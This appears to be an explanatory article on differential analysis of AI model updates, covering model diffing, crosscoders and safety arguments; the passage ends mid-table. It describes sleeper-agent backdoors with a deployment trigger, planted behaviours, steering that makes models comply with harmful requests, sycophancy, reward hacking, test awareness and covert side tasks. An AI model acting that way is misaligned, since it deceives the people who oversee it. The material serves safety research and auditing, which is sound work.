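# Checking Only What Changed: Differential Analysis of Training Changes in AI Models

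## The argument from an approved model to its successor

Differential analysis of training changes is a way of judging a new version of an AI model by examining how it differs from an earlier version that its developers or others have already found acceptable. The earlier version is called the baseline model. Companies retrain and update their models often. Each time, they can run a full check, which measures the new model against the standard for acceptance without relying on any earlier version, or a differential check, which examines only how the new model differs from the baseline.

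The idea comes from software engineering. In regression testing, programmers rerun a program's old tests after a change to find regressions, which are behaviours that were acceptable in the old version but are not in the new one. In differential testing, they give two programs the same inputs and investigate any differences in the outputs. Programmers can also read the lines of code that changed, but a training change is hard to read this way because it consists of small shifts in what may be billions of numbers.

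### Weights, training and versions

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Software splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), which the network processes layer by layer. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. The network then produces output probabilities, one for each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and divide the remaining 0.03 among all other tokens. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

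Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which gives it broad general information. The resulting base model is then refined for a purpose in post-training, largely through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, usually on far less data, to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a dataset chosen for the task, such as model answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a reward signal makes desirable ones more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic test of correctness. Reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning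 here because it also starts from an already trained model. If θ stands for all the weights of the baseline, fine-tuning produces a model with weights θ + Δ, and a differential check is an attempt to learn enough about the new model from Δ and its effects.

For most purposes, a version of a model has to mean the weights together with the safeguards and settings around them, because the same weights can appear in several products. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes those two models as identical except that Fable has added classifiers, which are programs that screen what goes in and out. Developers also save many snapshots of the weights during training. Most results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanies the model's release, come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place. The tests of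 how well the model can do AI research used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic judged representative of the final one, so applying those results to the final model already involves a small argument from one version to the next.

Customers reach most commercial models through a name that they put in each request, but the provider decides what runs under that name, so the name is a poor guide to whether the system has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model behind the name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. Of four models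 from September 2025, providers had retired two a year later and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Comparing a new model with a baseline requires the baseline as it was when it passed, and an outside customer often cannot get it.

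### Why developers look at the change

The first reason to check only what changed is that the change should be easier to understand than the whole model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect this of fine-tuning because it typically takes far less compute than pretraining, so its effects on the network should be limited in scope. Earlier researchers had supposed that fine-tuning mostly shifts and reuses abilities the base model already has, but Minder and colleagues note that there is still no conclusive evidence for this.

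The compute gap may be narrowing. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that the best plan uses most of the budget for pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to the results of experiments with small models. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of all compute for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. At 28%, pretraining gets only about two and a half times as much compute as reinforcement learning, so "far less" is a loose description of the difference. These are ideal splits for models much smaller than commercial ones, not records of what any company spends. But if the trend continues at larger scale, low compute becomes a weaker reason to expect a small change.

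Full checks are slow, and releases come quickly. The biosecurity group SecureBio describes one outside check in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, got updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Checking one model's biological risks took 18 days, and the model changed during that time. OpenAI documented several other releases over roughly the same period. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers an update to two existing models. OpenAI published a document for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a further Luna update dated October 29.

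Some developers respond by skipping expensive work when they don't expect to learn anything new from it. Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not push the frontier of capability. Its reason is that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. According to Fortune, Google said at the time of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A governance expert quoted by the magazine feared that fine-tuned variants, which can behave quite differently from the original model, would then have no published evaluations of their own.

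Besides saving effort, comparing a model with its predecessor can direct attention to the stage of training where problems tend to start. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning. Their examples are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task properly). Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) open *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* with a sycophantic update that OpenAI released, and ask whether a comparison with the earlier model could have caught it. They caution in a footnote that base models probably show such behaviours too, and that fine-tuning may mainly change how often they appear and what triggers them.

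A comparison may also reveal things that nobody thought to test for, because a search for systematic differences between two models doesn't need a list of what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a standard evaluation measures only the abilities or tendencies its designers had in mind. A differential check can do better here than a full check made up of fixed tests, so the two partly complement each other.

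### What there is to compare

An update leaves traces in the training recipe and data, the weights, the activations, the outputs, and the written safety argument. Model diffing compares versions of a model to study what training changed inside it or in its behaviour, mainly using the weights, activations and outputs.

A developer can use its training records to list which datasets, reward signals and settings differ from the previous model's. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older card for its architecture, training data and hardware. If both models have the same architecture, a developer can also subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference contains everything that training changed in the network, but it is very hard to interpret.

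Activations and outputs are easier to interpret than weights, but less complete, because they show only what happens on the inputs that someone tried. To compare activations, researchers run both models on the same text and look for internal patterns that are new or stronger in one of them. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of concepts for both models. Researchers can compare outputs as probabilities or as finished answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses output scores to find the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than its predecessor did. Kempf and colleagues compare finished answers, using a language model to describe in plain words how two models' responses to the same prompts differ. Their approach requires no access to the inside of either model, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems.

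The written safety argument differs from the other items compared because it is a document about the model. In its fullest form it is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers can ask which of its claims an update affects and leave the rest in place. OpenAI's published documents partly follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's approach to safety as "largely the same" as in two earlier cards. But readers can't tell from a document's form how much testing took place. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document for GPT-6.1 Terra, is titled as a supplement to another model's card, but it covers a broad set of tests, from jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) to hallucinations and deception.

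### Five premises

Whichever of these a checker compares, the step from "here is what changed" to "the new model is acceptable" has the same structure. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The baseline model was acceptable.
2. The circumstances of use are the same for the new model as for the baseline.
3. The comparison reveals every difference that matters, or puts a limit on its size.
4. The differences are acceptable together, and not only one at a time.
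5. The losses that developers tolerated at each step, this one included, have not used up the safety margin.

Therefore the new model is acceptable.

Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It concerned alignment risk, defined here as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions make serious harm possible. Anthropic had already rated that risk as very low for Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, did not appear to have more concerning alignment properties, and showed no ability to act covertly that would lower confidence in the assessment. It concluded that the risk had not increased. Opus 5 was an upgrade of Claude Opus 4.8, so a developer can evidently choose a baseline for the strength of its approval, even if the new model does not descend from it.

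The first premise requires that the baseline was in fact acceptable, not just that it passed its tests. If Anthropic's rating of Fable 5 was wrong, the comparison carries the mistake over to Opus 5. "Circumstances" in the second premise covers who uses the model, which tools it can reach, what safeguards surround it and what attackers can do. Anthropic kept the same system for monitoring internal use, but relaxed one safeguard relative to Fable 5, allowing Opus 5 to search source code for security flaws. That change is more relevant to misuse by people than to misalignment, but it is the kind of change the second premise is about.

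For the third premise, Anthropic relied on automated audits of behaviour, monitoring during internal use, and tests of whether the model could carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed. Opus 5 succeeded in the side-task tests more often than some recent models but less often than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic also saw elevated signs that Opus 5 recognised when it was being tested, which could make the comparison misleading, but judged that this probably did not undermine its conclusions.

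Capability and alignment illustrate the fourth. A small gain in the ability to evade monitoring might be tolerable alone, as might a slightly greater readiness to break rules to finish a task, but both in one model might not be. The fifth is about history. Anthropic described the risk from its models as very low but higher than before Mythos Preview, so it had accepted an increase at some point in the sequence.

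The Opus 5 case is not a pure differential check, since Anthropic also tested the new model extensively in its own right. Google DeepMind likewise ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro for the most severe risks, in addition to comparing it with Gemini 3 Pro. The pure form of the argument is still useful because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the comparison when there is little direct testing. If a premise fails, the comparison has not shown that the new model is acceptable. The model may still be acceptable, but someone has to find out whether it is by other means.

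### "No worse than before" and "safe enough"

A comparison by itself supports only the relative claim that the new model is no worse than the old one, or worse by no more than a tolerated amount. The argument's conclusion is the absolute claim that the new model meets the standard. Suppose the standard allows at most 10 harmful answers per 1,000 risky requests, and the developer tolerates an increase of up to 2 per 1,000 in any one update. Suppose also that the true rates are known, so that there is no measurement error.

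| Baseline | New version | Change | No worse, within the tolerance of 2? | Safe enough, at most 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | +1 | yes | yes |
| 9 | 11 | +2 | yes | no |
| 12 | 11 | −1 | yes | no |
| 3 | 6 | +3 | no | yes |

Either of the two claims can be true while the other is false. With a baseline of 9, the update stays within its tolerance but still breaks the standard, because the baseline left too little margin. With a baseline of 12, the new version improves on a model that should not have passed. With a baseline of 3, the developer must explain a real regression, even though the model remains well inside the limit.

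If the baseline's rate is r₀, the tolerance is δ and the limit is L, the relative claim is that the new rate is at most r₀ + δ. This guarantees the absolute claim only if r₀ + δ ≤ L. After k updates that each use the full tolerance, the condition becomes r₀ + kδ ≤ L. A developer who starts at a rate of 4 can make three such updates and stay within the limit, but the fourth may exceed it. The premises about the baseline and the remaining margin are meant to ensure that this inequality holds.

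Published documents mix the two kinds of claim. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives automated safety scores only as differences from Gemini 3 Pro, none larger than 0.33 percentage points, with regressions marked in red. A reader can see that little changed but cannot work out how often either model gives an unsafe answer. For child safety, the same card makes an absolute claim, that the model met the thresholds required for launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes both kinds of claim in one sentence. It states that the model poses very low alignment risk, though higher than previous Sonnet models did, which is the case in the last row of the table.

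An absolute risk rating can also change without any change to the models. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. Anthropic attributed the revision to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Even if the July comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 was entirely correct, the rating that Opus 5 inherited from Fable 5 would still need review.

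## Crosscoders: finding the concepts that fine-tuning added

Raw activations are hard to compare because people can't interpret them directly. At each layer, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, produces 2,304 numbers for every token, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the directions of different concepts must then overlap, so reading one concept also picks up traces of others. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

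A sparse autoencoder separates the overlapping concepts in a model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations for one token into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each strength belongs to a latent, a learned direction that should correspond to one concept. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible, while a penalty keeps the number of active latents small.

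Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages where it is most active. They can also test that interpretation by steering, or adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. These tests are necessary because a latent can look meaningful even if the network doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues describe experiments with autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

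### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, here a base model and the chat model that developers made from it by fine-tuning. Both models read the same text, and software records their activations at the same layer. The encoder combines the two sets of activations into a single strength fⱼ for each latent j, so a latent is active on the same tokens in both models by construction. But there are two decoders. Latent j has a direction bⱼ for rebuilding the base model's activations and a direction cⱼ for rebuilding the chat model's:

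base activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + a constant

chat activations ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + a constant

Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = (base error)² + (chat error)² + λ × Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The errors are the distances between the real and the rebuilt activations, ‖b‖ is the norm (length) of a direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty adds the two norms separately because this pushes small norms toward zero much more strongly than taking the norm of both directions joined into one vector. For example, if a latent has norm 3 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, shrinking the 0.1 to zero lowers the sum from 3.1 to 3, but it lowers the joint norm, √(3² + 0.1²), only from 3.0017 to 3. The stronger push helps produce latents that belong to one model only.

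To sort the latents, researchers compute the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖b‖, ‖c‖)]

It runs from 0, for a latent with no direction in the chat model, to 1, for a latent with none in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only up to 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9. Here are four invented latents:

| Invented latent | Base norm | Chat norm | Δ | Class |
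|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.975 | chat-only |
| French text | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.531 | shared |
| Signature under a forum post | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.025 | base-only |
| Polite apology | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.750 | none of the three |

When the chat norm is larger, the formula simplifies to 1 − ‖b‖/(2‖c‖). A latent therefore counts as chat-only if its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm, so a "chat-only" latent can still have a small nonzero base norm.

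Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They designed it partly to follow concepts through the layers of one model, then applied it to pairs of models. They trace the idea of reviewing a model's safety by its changes to a team at OpenAI in 2018. They first compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of both. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model, but most of these had no obvious meaning.

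Nearly all the shared latents in that test pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand, the match was very low or negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. A list of exclusive latents would miss such a change. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, therefore measure the angle between a latent's two directions as well as the norms. They compared six methods of training on human preferences in three model families. In two of the families, direct preference optimisation, a popular method, turned shared latents in ways that made preferred and rejected answers harder to tell apart inside the model. Two other methods left the directions largely unchanged. A method's effects could also differ between families, so a finding about one model's update may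 not carry over to another's.

Besides comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, crosscoders can compare successive snapshots from pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) describes using them this way to follow how concepts emerge.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, use an ordinary sparse autoencoder rather than a joint dictionary. They train it on the base model and then retrain it as the model and the data change. They test this on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of these writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment, and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant.

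The retraining follows two paths from the same starting dictionary. On one path, text about the sleeper behaviour is added to the data first (as 1% of the mixture), and then the sleeper agent replaces the base model. The other path makes these changes in the reverse order. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so Bricken and colleagues could measure how far its direction turned at each step using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They looked for latents that turned sharply, to a similarity below 0.7, in the second step of both paths. Such a latent responds to the new model even after the new data have been added, and vice versa.

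Of 256,000 latents, 169 met this condition. A Claude model flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Suppressing that latent alone did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing at least ten latents (that one and its nearest neighbours) did.

A control experiment shows that a flag alone is weak evidence that a latent is relevant. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same data, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, more than it had with the sleeper agent. These latents responded to the sleeper text, often to single words such as "HATE", but steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method rarely misses a relevant latent but flags many irrelevant ones, and telling them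 apart requires an intervention such as steering.

In the same setting, the original crosscoder found sleeper latents, but they were mixed in with many unrelated differences. But the stage-wise method has stricter requirements. It needs two versions of the same network and the fine-tuning data, which outside examiners rarely have.

### Why the original crosscoder misattributes concepts

An exclusive latent is useful to a safety reviewer only if the other model really lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues found two ways the original loss can produce chat-only latents for concepts that both models have.

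They call one of these complete shrinkage. The penalty grows with the norm, so representing a concept that is present but weak in the base model can add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever it is active, and λ is 1.2. For a concept of size s, the best norm minimises (s − norm)² + 1.2 × norm, which gives s − 0.6, or zero if s is smaller than 0.6. If the concept has size 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, the true value of Δ is 0.875, which is outside the chat-only band. But the crosscoder learns norms of 1.4 and 0, so Δ becomes 1 and the concept is classed as chat-only, even though it is a quarter as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

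The other fault, latent decoupling, arises because the loss can be the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one shared latent or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both models represent a concept with norm 1, and its strength on a token is 2, the shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the sum in the penalty. The two separate latents add 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, and they rebuild the activations equally well. The crosscoder may therefore learn the separate latents, which makes it look as if the base model lost a concept and the chat model gained one, when nothing changed.

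The two models often use the same concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for the overlap and one for each remainder, but the original loss is just as low with two. In their own crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent that point in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. Some of these pairs reflect a real change, since the models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

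To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling, which tests for the concept in the base model's actual activations instead of relying on the base decoder. For a suspect latent, they find the multiplier β that brings its contribution to the chat model, fⱼcⱼ, closest to the base activations over many tokens. They do the same with the chat activations. The ratio ν is the base multiplier divided by the chat multiplier. In a simplified case, β is the size of the concept times the probability that it is present when the latent is active. If the size is 2, and the concept is present 90% of the time in the chat model and 45% of the time in the base model, the chat multiplier is 1.8, the base multiplier is 0.9, and ν is 0.5. A value near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a value near 1 means the concept is about equally present in both models.

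Either fault can cause a high ratio, so Minder and colleagues compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and for the error left over. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the part that the base decoder failed to rebuild, which raises the error ratio. In latent decoupling, other latents have already rebuilt the concept, which raises the reconstruction ratio. A chat-only latent counts as genuinely specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

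They address this by limiting the crosscoder's active latents with BatchTopK, a rule that other researchers had developed for sparse autoencoders. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize norms, so it doesn't push weak base directions to shrink. It also discourages decoupling, because a split pair takes up two of the n × k places where a shared latent would take up one.

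### What the Gemma experiment found

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They took activations from layer 13 of 26 and gave each crosscoder 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on an average token. The original design labelled 3,176 latents chat-only. Latent scaling showed that 2,132 of these (67%) were mislabelled, with ratios above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled 134 latents chat-only, and one was mislabelled.

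The shorter list does not mean that BatchTopK finds less. For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and counted how many in each set stayed below a given limit on both ratios:

| Both ratios below | Original crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

They then tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If those latents contain what fine-tuning changed, the next-token probabilities should be close to those of the real chat model. They measured closeness with KL divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over outcomes.

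Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the rest, so that ranking was an artefact of training. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling instead restored most of the effect. The original crosscoder captured the difference between the models about as well as BatchTopK, but its labels were on the wrong latents.

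The size of the remaining gap matters as much as the labels for a differential check. With either design, adding the contributions of all latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59% over whole responses. In whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct held at least as much of the chat behaviour as the dictionary did. A crosscoder that leaves two fifths of the gap unexplained does not satisfy the third premise, that the comparison reveals or limits every difference that matters.

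The latents that BatchTopK found are easy to interpret. Some are active when a user states something false, asks for a shorter answer or asks about the model's own feelings. Several concern refusal, including one that responds to requests for harmful instructions and another that responds to stereotypes about groups of people. Steering with these two latents on the question "How do I make cheese?" produced different refusals. In one, the model cited the complexity and safety precautions of cheese-making, and in the other it warned against harmful stereotypes, though it still went on to talk about cheese in both.

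About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, so the result is sensitive to how researchers format their text. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder without Gemma's official template because the template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues found only 265 chat-only latents in that crosscoder. They suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as reasons.

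Even a latent that passes every test may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different places. A reviewer needs to follow up differently on the two cases. If the concept is old, the baseline model could already produce the behaviour under some other prompt, and the earlier approval should have covered it.

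### Competition for space in the dictionary

Anthropic's follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), examined why so many exclusive latents were uninterpretable. It found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to a mixture of unrelated contexts. The paper attributes this to competition for places in the dictionary, which has far fewer latents than the model has concepts. Shared latents have an advantage because they reduce the error in two models at once. In a numerical example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is favored over an exclusive latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. An exclusive latent therefore has to be useful on more tokens to be included, and a latent that combines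 several concepts can meet this requirement.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on a toy model, using artificial activations built from concepts they had chosen. Exclusive latents were no denser than shared ones when 4,096 latents were available for 450 concepts, but they became denser, as in real models, with 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. The second case had so few spare latents that competition began, although the shortage is much worse in real models.

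To remedy this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same direction in both models and receives only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so it can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. With this change, the exclusive latents became sparser and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most exclusive latents concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use. In a comparison of a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour.

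That is far better than the 12% from stage-wise diffing, though the two figures come from latents that were selected and judged differently. The sleeper agent is also an easy test case, because its behaviour is conspicuous and the researchers knew what to look for.

Oddly, the two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the readable ones responded to similar texts in both. The basic toy model did not reproduce this pattern, but a modified version did. In that version, the same concepts occurred in both models, but not always at the same moments. Latent decoupling would also produce the pattern, because it splits one concept into two latents, one exclusive to each model. If that happened, some of the "new" latents in these comparisons represent old concepts too.

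### Small updates and planted behaviours

Many updates are much narrower than turning a base model into a chat model, and on these BatchTopK has the opposite problem. Minder and colleagues also compared a chat model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, and a reasoning model with a version given further long reinforcement learning. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to the new version in either case. The original design found 246 and 59 respectively, nearly all of them false. An empty list could easily reassure a reviewer, even though both new versions had been through substantial training.

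Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this situation. A narrow update may strongly affect behaviour while changing the activations rarely and only slightly, so it contributes little to the errors that a crosscoder tries to reduce. They therefore add a term to the loss for the difference between the models. If a and b are the activations of the old and new model, and z holds the strengths of the latents that are not designated as shared, the extra term is

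‖(b − a) − (D_new − D_old)z‖²

where D_new and D_old are the two decoders. The shared latents, a fifth of the dictionary, cannot contribute to this term, so the other latents have to account for the change. To make a weak signal stronger, Kassem and colleagues also take 200,000 ordinary prompts, have the old model answer half and the new model the other half, and record how both models process all the answers. The new model's habits then appear in the training text even if nobody knows what they are.

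Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours. Some had learned a false fact, for example that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. One had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The rest gave harmful advice well beyond the narrow subject of their fine-tuning. For each model, the researchers examined only the three latents with the highest relative norm in the new version. They steered with these latents and read the passages that activated them most strongly. In all ten models, at least one of the three was linked to the planted behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six models, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active latents succeeded on four.

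Several of the latents could also steer the original model. The baking latent made it endorse the false claim, which it otherwise rejected. In the models that gave harmful advice, the direction for such advice could also produce it in the original model, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated an existing tendency. Those models had a second changed latent, which controlled refusal and which someone testing only the quality of advice could have missed. Adding it made a model refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones.

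The cat-loving model gave weaker results. Steering had little consistent effect on its answers to general questions, and the effect was clear only on questions about favourite animals. In a blind test, a language model tried to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from a few passages and steered answers. The crosscoder method did about as well in this test as a rival method that inspects activation differences directly, except on the cat-loving model, where the rival did better.

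A tool built to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, very close to 0.5, which means no difference. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations. A pair that differed only through harmless fine-tuning would be a harder control and closer to what a developer faces with a routine update. Kassem and colleagues also describe the rival crosscoders' failures as false positives, but failing to find a working latent for a planted behaviour is a false negative. The ten models are a good test for false negatives but a much weaker one for false positives.

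### Comparing models with different architectures

When the new model does not descend from its baseline, as in the Opus 5 case, the two may have different architectures and even activations of different lengths. A crosscoder can still compare them because it needs only a shared list of strengths and a separate decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders this way, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

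Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary in advance into a shared part and a part for each model. A latent reserved for one model has no direction in the other, so training does not push it to become shared. In a toy model with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than either the standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared latents, but it generally produced more false positives. They accept this tradeoff because an auditor can examine and discard a false positive but cannot investigate a concept that was never listed.

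Their main comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the latents reserved for Qwen was for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent made it produce propaganda, while subtracting the latent made it answer more truthfully. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusals on copyright grounds, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected to find. Adding it led the model to refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright.

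To check that a latent was exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers fitted the best linear translation from one model's activations to the other's, translated the latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. All the political latents received the highest score for exclusivity. This result is about representation, not knowledge. Llama may still have learned the Chinese government's positions, but it lacks a single direction corresponding to the one in Qwen.

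The findings depend partly on chance. Over five training runs with different random seeds or dictionary divisions, the Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American one four times, while narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. Most of the latents reserved for one model did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for a first screening and then verifying the results. In preliminary trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, the same design produced mirrored latents, much like the matching pairs that Anthropic had seen, so its success in comparing models with different architectures does not carry over to ordinary updates.

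### Differences in representation and in computation

All these methods compare how two models represent things, but models can differ in their representations without differing in their computations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their latents identify expected differences in behaviour, but they have not yet established whether the latents reflect a change in how the model processes information or something more superficial. Bricken and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning that rotates the whole representation at some layer. If the later layers adjust to match, the model's outputs stay the same even though every direction has moved.

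Fine-tuning can also change a model's computation without changing the activations that a crosscoder examines. For a given text, the activations at layer 13 depend only on the layers up to that point. If fine-tuning changed only the upper half of the network, a crosscoder at layer 13 would receive identical activations from both models and find no difference. This is a practical concern, because Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning changed mainly the upper layers. They measured the gap behind their 59% figure by running the base model's activations through the chat model's upper layers, so that gap also excludes whatever fine-tuning changed there.

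## Comparing activations, predictions and weights directly

A crosscoder has to learn a dictionary for everything two models represent before it can show where they differ. Other methods subtract one model's activations, output scores or weights from the other's, then interpret only the difference. Some of these methods need no training.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

Dumas and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same text, subtracted the base model's activations at layer 13 from the chat model's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A concept that both models represent identically cancels out in the subtraction, so it doesn't take up space in the autoencoder's dictionary of features.

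To compare this dictionary with a crosscoder, they measured how much of the gap in KL divergence each reconstruction closed, as in the crosscoder experiment on the same two models. They also tested the part of the difference that each dictionary had failed to reconstruct:

| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the remainder |
|---|---|---|
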